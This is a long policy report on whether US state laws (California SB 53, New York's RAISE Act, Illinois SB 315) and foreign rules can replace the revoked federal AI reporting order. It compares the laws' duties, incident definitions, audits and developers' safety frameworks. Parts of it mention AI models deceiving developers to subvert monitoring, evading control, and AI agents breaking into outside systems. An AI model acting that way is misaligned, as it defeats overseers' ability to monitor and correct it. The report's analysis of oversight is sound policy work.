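# State, foreign and international AI rules as hedges against a reversal of US federal policy

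## The federal reversal and what a hedge would have to preserve

The federal government can regulate companies that build AI systems in the United States, and so can each state in which they do business. The European Union sets conditions for selling in Europe, and international bodies draw up treaties and reporting schemes. When one of these authorities drops a safety requirement, a similar rule elsewhere may still bind the same companies, and a rule meant to do this is called a hedge.

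The idea was tested in practice on 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own safety laws, and the EU's 2024 AI Act has begun to apply to the same models.

Few companies fall under any of these rules. The laws are written for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and several of the laws set the cutoff at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. "Large" frontier developers, which also exceed a revenue threshold, have extra duties.

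### What Washington required before 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to government (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Section 4.2, the part that applied to private companies, told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term covers large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control.

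Such a company had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from interference. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty began at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

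This was only a duty to inform. Companies did not have to reach a given score, delay a release or publish anything. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on red-teaming, they had to report only the results of relevant tests they had chosen to run, so a developer could have little to report simply because it had done little testing.

The duty also had a narrow legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the next president could cancel the duty by executive order.

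Commerce used the power on 26 January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, the bureau proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, then answer its questions in confidence within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. It noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so it was building a reporting system for the next generation of models. The bureau had not made the rule final when Biden left office, so the survey was the only part of the scheme that ever bound a developer in practice.

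Everything else was voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, later signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not let the public see the testing and did not include all frontier companies.

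The binding requirement that a hedge would have to preserve is therefore smaller than the word "reversal" suggests. A handful of firms had to report confidentially on their training, the security of their model weights and their test results. The voluntary testing was arguably more valuable, but a company could have quit it under Biden too.

### What 2025 removed and what it left

Trump revoked Order 14110 along with 77 other earlier actions in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but gives no reason for ending the reports on AI training.

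Trump gave the reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed that policy. He also ordered officials to revise two memoranda on AI within the federal government and to produce an action plan within 180 days.

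The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, kept safety testing. The House Science Committee's (2026) charter for a hearing on the plan listed "advancing AI evaluations" among the plan's points of agreement with an earlier bipartisan House report. However, companies no longer had any duty to take part in testing.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, which was founded to test models for danger, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would go on making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a new task. The foreign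 rules it was now meant to resist include some of the hedges this report considers.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. But MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both views can be right. The government's priorities did change, as Lutnick's words about ending "censorship and regulations" show. But the institute had never had the power to make a company hand over a model, and renaming it removed no requirement.

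### A policy that kept moving

In December 2025, Trump extended his opposition to AI rules from federal rules to state ones with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The direction of federal policy looked settled then, but within five months his administration was discussing measures stricter than anything Biden had required.

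The cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose previews raised fears about how fast attackers could exploit software flaws. According to the National Law Review, officials considered in May 2026 requiring developers of certain frontier models to get government clearance before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

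Defense One (2026) reported that the administration then scuttled one version of an order after the industry complained of overregulation, and replaced it two weeks later with one that provided for less oversight. An earlier outline had called for 90 days of government access to a model before its public release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, offers a voluntary framework for up to 30 days of access before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted the order as an attempt to give the government early access to advanced systems without a formal approval process.

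Defense One also wrote that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing. The wording in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is narrower. It says that nothing in the relevant section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or preclearance, which leaves intact any powers agencies hold under other laws. The difference matters because the same administration has been willing to use compulsion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer in mid-2026 therefore faced no standing federal requirement, but there was some risk that the government would suddenly compel it to act.

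On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The document fills a single page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. It commits each company to four layers of control:

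- monitoring of models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to other computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

On paper this goes further than Order 14110, which did not call for an auditor, but it has no enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

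The Accord now has deadlines, although a company that misses them breaks no law. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form their internal teams by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has legal powers that the Accord lacks. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, so he is offering existing law in place of new law. The National Law Review describes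 the FTC applying consumer protection law to what companies claim about their AI, including claims about safety. In principle, the FTC could use that law against a company that announces an audit and then skips it, but the law doesn't require any company to announce one.

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. One Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, is already reworking it so that it would displace only weaker state laws.

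None of this restores a federal requirement soon. Trump holds the veto until January 2029, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats are short of both. The election did, however, probably shorten the gap. In early 2025 state legislators had to plan for an indefinite absence of federal rules. By December 2026 a federal statute within a few years had become a reasonable bet, though it might either strengthen the state rules or preempt them.

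### What counts as a hedge

A venue here is any authority that can set or enforce rules: a US state, the federal government, a foreign government or an international body. A hedge is a rule in one venue meant to preserve a safety requirement if another venue drops it. The term comes from finance, where a hedge is a position that pays when the main one loses. Complying with two sets of similar rules costs money while both venues keep the requirement, and the hedge is useful only if the other venue drops it.

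People also defend state and foreign AI laws as replacements for federal law, as laboratories, or as models, and each implies a different test of success. A replacement is meant to be permanent. Its supporters think the state or foreign government is the right place for the rule, and they would want to keep it even if Washington acted. A laboratory, in the sense Justice Louis Brandeis used in 1932 when he wrote of states trying "novel social and economic experiments", tests whether a policy works. It can succeed by showing that the policy is a bad one, which would not help anyone relying on the law for protection. A model is a state law that shapes later federal law. The National Law Review describes this as a familiar pattern, in which states act first and Congress eventually borrows from their laws. A model succeeds once Congress copies it, even if the federal law then preempts the state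 one.

A hedge has to stay in force while the federal requirement is gone, and it fails if it lapses for a year during that time. It can end once the requirement returns, and it doesn't have to serve as an example for other lawmakers. One statute can serve all these purposes, and legislators seldom pick just one. California's SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, could turn out to be an excellent example for Congress but a mediocre hedge.

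### The argument in six premises

The case for relying on other venues depends on several linked claims, and if any of them is false, those venues will replace only part of the lost protection, or none of it.

1. An equivalent requirement exists elsewhere. It has to resemble what Washington dropped, namely information about large training runs, the security of weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests. A strict law on hiring software or children's chatbots does not help, however good it is.

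2. It binds the developer. The rule must be in force, reach a company based in the United States and carry a penalty. A treaty that no state has ratified fails here, and so does a code that a company may decline to sign.

3. It survives pressure from the national government. Congress can displace state law (preemption), the executive can sue states or threaten their funding, and the United States can answer foreign rules with tariffs.

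4. It changes conduct. A developer may already be doing what the rule demands, or may meet it with a document that alters nothing inside the company. In either case the rule is alive and the protection it adds is small. This premise is the hardest to check, since nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the rule.

5. The functions lost are ones another venue can perform. A state office can receive a report about a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Judging that report against classified knowledge of such weapons is a different task.

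6. The venues do not all fail together. Suppose that three venues each have an even chance of dropping their rule. If the chances are independent, all three rules vanish one time in eight. If a single cause drives all three, such as a determined White House or a race with China that frightens every government equally, they vanish one time in two, and the second and third hedges have added nothing.

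## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

A state law can replace the lost federal reports only if it collects much the same information from much the same companies. Three states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, more than eleven months after Trump revoked the Biden order, so for most of 2025 no American law required what the order had required. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

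The three laws share most of their wording. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's legislature first passed a rather different bill, then replaced much of it with California's language. Illinois borrowed from both. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in these states anyway. The shared wording makes it cheaper to comply with all three laws, but it also means that a gap in California's definitions is usually present in the other two.

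### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

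Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
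- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, a model does not create a catastrophic risk by outputting information that is publicly available elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for finding and reducing these risks. Ten subjects are compulsory, including the capabilities at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The framework must also deal with models that the company uses only internally, and with the chance that such a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes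 a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

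A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and no transparency report is due during that time. SB 53 partly covers this period by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer names another reasonable schedule. They are the closest the law comes to the old federal reports, because they regularly inform officials about risks from unreleased models. But they need not state a model's size or what the company plans to train next.

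The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, from large and smaller frontier developers alike. An event counts if it fits one of these descriptions:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
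- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the legislature and governor will get an anonymised yearly summary.

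The law "sets a high bar" for what companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If AI agents escape a test and break into another company's computers, the incident is not a reportable loss of control unless someone is injured. Without an injury, the developer would have to report it only if it met another of the law's definitions, most plausibly the one on deception.

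SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the whistleblower every month. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

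Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report an incident, but the act sets no fine if it fails to do so. The New York and Illinois acts also limit penalties to large developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and negotiated amendments that she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the result as "narrower and less punitive" than the bill lawmakers passed in June 2025.

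The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and definition of a critical safety incident as California's law, and requires the same framework and transparency reports. Its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying its report by prolonging its investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

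Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers fund the office in proportionate shares. Every two years they must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their main owners and three people the state can contact. Without a current statement they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file. The requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not let the office reject a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous.

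The office's power to make rules may matter more. Without new legislation, the office can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as more information after an incident. A rule requiring notice of large training runs would arguably fall within that power, and it would restore some of the reporting that Commerce used to collect. A developer would probably challenge such a rule in court.

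New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state's law protects whistleblowers less than California's does. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes employee protections in the version before the amendments, but the final act has no such section.

### Illinois's SB 315 and the new market for audits

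Illinois added the most. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, with Republicans among the sponsors (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline and scale of penalties. Developers report incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and renew it every year.

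From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departure from the act's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

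Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. That is accurate, but the auditor verifies only compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, so a company that follows a weak framework should pass. The audit is more useful against a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it. In California, outsiders can hardly detect this unless an employee tells them.

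The Illinois framework requirement also does not start until 2028, so in 2027 the act will mainly add incident reports, disclosure statements and whistleblower protection.

California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from performing audits needed for compliance with state law. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for the higher status of "independent verification organization". If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so developers have some reason to buy one voluntarily.

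Nine days later Newsom signed an order to speed up both laws. It calls for criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked officials to recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether the state should require auditors inside laboratories, outside checks on the frameworks, and an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models. Another proposal would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported. The order did not impose any of these measures on developers.

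### When a federal standard can stand in for the state's

All three acts allow a developer to meet a state duty by following a federal standard. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The document must set incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to the office that it will use the federal standard, following it counts as compliance with SB 53's section on incidents, and breaching it counts as a violation of SB 53.

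Federal guidance is often voluntary, but a developer that opts into designated guidance gives California's attorney general the power to enforce it, at least until the developer withdraws its declaration.

Under the same clause, if Washington repeals the federal standard or weakens it so much that it no longer qualifies, the Office of Emergency Services must revoke the designation. The developer then has to report to the state again, without a new vote by any legislature. This design is close to ideal for a hedge, because companies avoid reporting twice while both rules exist, and the state duty returns when the federal one disappears. Its main weakness is delay, since the developer can rely on the designation until the office revokes it, and the act sets no deadline for doing so. By then, California may also have no recent reports of its own, because the federal standard need not require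 developers to send the state copies.

New York closed that last gap by requiring developers to send its office a copy of every federal incident report at the same time they file it. Illinois is stricter about deferring to federal rules. Compliance with a designated federal standard can count as compliance with the whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.

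For now the clauses have nothing obvious to apply to. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) noted in September that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Under the contract exception, a federal agency that buys AI services could in principle write terms that forbid a disclosure California would otherwise require.

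### The state duties beside the lost federal ones

The table compares the laws with what Order 14110 required companies to report. "Exceeded" means a state requires more than the order did, and "matched" means it obtains broadly similar information.

| Federal element | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Missing | Missing | Missing |
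| Protection of training from interference | Matched only for unreleased weights | Matched only for unreleased weights | Matched only for unreleased weights, from 2028 |
| Who owns and holds the weights | Missing | Missing, though the company's main owners are on file | Missing, though the company's main owners are on file |
| How the company guards the weights | Exceeded | Exceeded | Exceeded from 2028 |
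| Results of red-team tests | Matched in summary | Matched in summary | Matched in summary, with the framework in force from 2028 |
| Location and capacity of large computing clusters | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Lower threshold for models trained on biological data | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The state laws go further than the Biden order on protecting model weights because they require a large developer to publish its security practices and follow them. The order only required the developer to describe them to the Commerce Department. The comparison is closer on red-team tests, because the public now gets a summary, which the order did not provide, but the government has lost confidential access to the results themselves, which may have revealed more than a company would publish.

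Most of the missing information is about models that companies have yet to train. Companies don't have to tell any state that they are about to train a very large system, when they will start, or which computers they will use. The summaries on internal use help only once a company has a model to assess.

The state laws also cover less than Order 14110 did. The order had no revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue owed the same reports as Google. Under the state laws, that start-up must produce incident reports and a transparency report, but not a framework or risk summaries. The state laws also lack the order's lower threshold for biological models, so a specialised model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations was reportable under the order but falls far below the states' cutoff.

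The order, however, had no deadline for reporting accidents, no protection for whistleblowers and no independent audit. The first premise of the case for a hedge is that an equivalent requirement exists elsewhere. This premise therefore holds fairly well for models that large companies release, but fails for advance notice of what they plan to build.

### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it nationwide. On the morning of 1 March 2027, it discovers that hackers have copied the model's weights. The developer is a large frontier developer in all three states because it used three times the threshold amount of computing to train the model and has four times the threshold revenue.

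The developer does not have to send any of the three states an incident report. Each act counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and so far nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour rule does not require a report either, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and on a literal reading this theft is not yet one.

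The company still has some obligations. If it had neglected the security practices in its published framework, California or New York could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it materially changes the framework in response to the theft, it must publish the change within 30 days. It may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The California or Illinois act would protect a member of its security team who went to the attorney general believing that the theft creates a specific and substantial danger.

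Now suppose that at 9 a.m. on 10 March the company learns that the thieves used the model in an attack on a hospital, and that a patient was injured as a result. The theft has become a critical safety incident, and the deadlines are as follows:

- New York: a report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on 13 March.
- Illinois: a report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, also by 9 a.m. on 13 March.
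- California: a report to the Office of Emergency Services by 25 March.

If more people are in imminent danger, all three acts also require the company to alert an appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency by 9 a.m. on 11 March. None specifies which agency.

If it misses the ordinary deadlines, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or 0.05% of its annual revenue. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois could cost $3 million, or 0.15%.

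The condition about injury is a serious flaw in a hedge, because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards, and officials would want to know about the theft before that happens. New York's original bill did not require an injury. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it listed unauthorized access to weights among the events that a developer had to report within 72 hours if they suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The Biden order had no rule on incidents, but after a theft, a company's last report on who held its weights would have been wrong.

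California's legislature was aware that theft can do other kinds of damage. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, and includes access to weights that results in property damage. But that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and the duty to report still depends on injury.

### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

A law that makes car manufacturers publish crash-test results imposes a duty to disclose, which a manufacturer can meet even if the results are terrible. If the law also sets a minimum result, it adds a duty to be safe.

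Nearly all the requirements in the three state acts are for disclosure, including transparency reports, incident reports, summaries on internal use and disclosure statements. The ban on false statements and the whistleblower rules help keep those disclosures honest, and Illinois's audits check them.

The duty to comply with one's own framework comes closest to a safety duty. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, and the company releases one anyway, California can fine it for the release, even if the company openly described the danger. But the state sets no limit on acceptable risk. The company chooses its own rules and can loosen them if it publishes the change and a justification. The prospect of a fine may even encourage companies' lawyers to replace firm promises in the framework with vague ones.

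In its findings, the California Legislature declared an intent "to create more transparency" and added that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, which the act itself does not require.

California and New York had both considered stricter rules. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, New York's earlier text prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this prohibition. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm and, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 the following year.

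Critics say SB 53 kept SB 1047's documentation requirements but dropped the duties that made them effective. A developer can publish an accurate report on a dangerous model and release the model the same day without violating SB 53, unless the developer's own framework ruled out the release.

SB 53's sponsors argued for a lighter law in its findings. They said that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public, so the state should first make reporting compulsory and uniform. Lawmakers could then use reliable evidence to respond to new dangers, and the findings expressly leave room for further legislation as smaller companies catch up. SB 53 also had expert backing that SB 1047 lacked. Newsom had convened a group of AI researchers in 2024, and the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)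 credits their report as the basis for the act. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents SB 813, which he sponsored, as enacting independent evaluation, one of the group's main recommendations.

The sponsors have a good argument for requiring disclosure before setting limits, since regulators can hardly set sensible limits on risks they cannot see. That argument is weaker as a defence of the act's narrow definition of an incident, which leaves some of the evidence regulators need unreported. Newsom seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since in 2026 he asked officials to reconsider a shutdown requirement that he had vetoed two years earlier.

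The missing safety duties matter less if the laws are meant only as a hedge, because Order 14110 did not require reasonable care or a shutdown switch either. California can also now hold a company to its own published framework, which was not possible under the order.

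## How state laws have been enforced and what developers changed

California can hold a company to its published framework, but this power is only as strong as the promises in the framework, which the company can rewrite. Whether the law changes what developers do therefore depends on what they have added to or removed from their frameworks since January 2026, and on how the state responds when a company's safeguards fail.

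### What developers published

The largest developers had frameworks before any state required one. Twelve companies published them after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, concludes that the most ambitious bills failed and that "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. SB 53 therefore did little to bring about the frameworks, but it made it illegal for a large developer to withdraw or ignore its own.

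Some companies wrote new documents with SB 53 in mind. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and the framework was in its fourth version by July 2026. According to Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, OpenAI later published a Frontier Governance Framework that links its existing safety practices to SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI revised their frameworks in 2026.

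Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The best framework earned about a third of the available marks, and the median was below a fifth.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a view from six months into the law's life. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The grades for the five American developers were:

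| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | D- | F | D |

Only Meta improved overall. The institute found that all five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A framework can lack all three and still satisfy SB 53.

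The overall grades are only a rough guide to compliance, because they also cover matters outside SB 53, such as military contracts and whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The column on frameworks is closer to what the law regulates. But those grades measure the quality of a company's framework and general approach, so a company could get a mediocre grade while following its framework perfectly.

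### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known of the frameworks. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the promise for which the policy was most widely known. Zhu (2026) compares the old and new texts in *Silent Revision*.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to compare a model still in training with any existing model that required its stricter security standard. The company wrote "we will pause training" if the new model was at least as capable and Anthropic had not yet put that security in place.

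Under Version 3.0, Anthropic's commitment to delay depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. These commitments do not apply in a close race. The revision also removed a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

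Anthropic had been weakening the pledge for some time. The first version of the policy committed the company to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this commitment with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. It also let the chief executive and another senior official approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

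Anthropic explained the 2026 change by saying that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and that some risks needed action by the whole industry. This is a serious argument, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unpersuaded. They called the change a "moving goalpost", noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and urged Anthropic to reverse it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that investors are to blame, because even a company founded on concern for safety needs their money to stay at the frontier and so comes under pressure to maximise profit.

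SB 53 was in force when Anthropic made the change, but it required very little. If the Responsible Scaling Policy counts as Anthropic's framework under the act, the company had 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic released a long explanation with the new text. The act did not require the company to get approval, consult anyone, or show that the new version was as safe as the old one.

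The act may not have applied to the change, either. In its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Zhu traces this wording almost directly to SB 53. If Anthropic uses that document to comply, the pause pledge was in a voluntary policy that California could not enforce through the framework rules. Even on the reading most favourable to the state, the pledge in version 2.2 was enforceable for less than two months.

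### How often companies weaken their frameworks

Anthropic's revision was unusual mainly for the attention it got. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. Zhu asked whether a reader could learn from a company's own explanation that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

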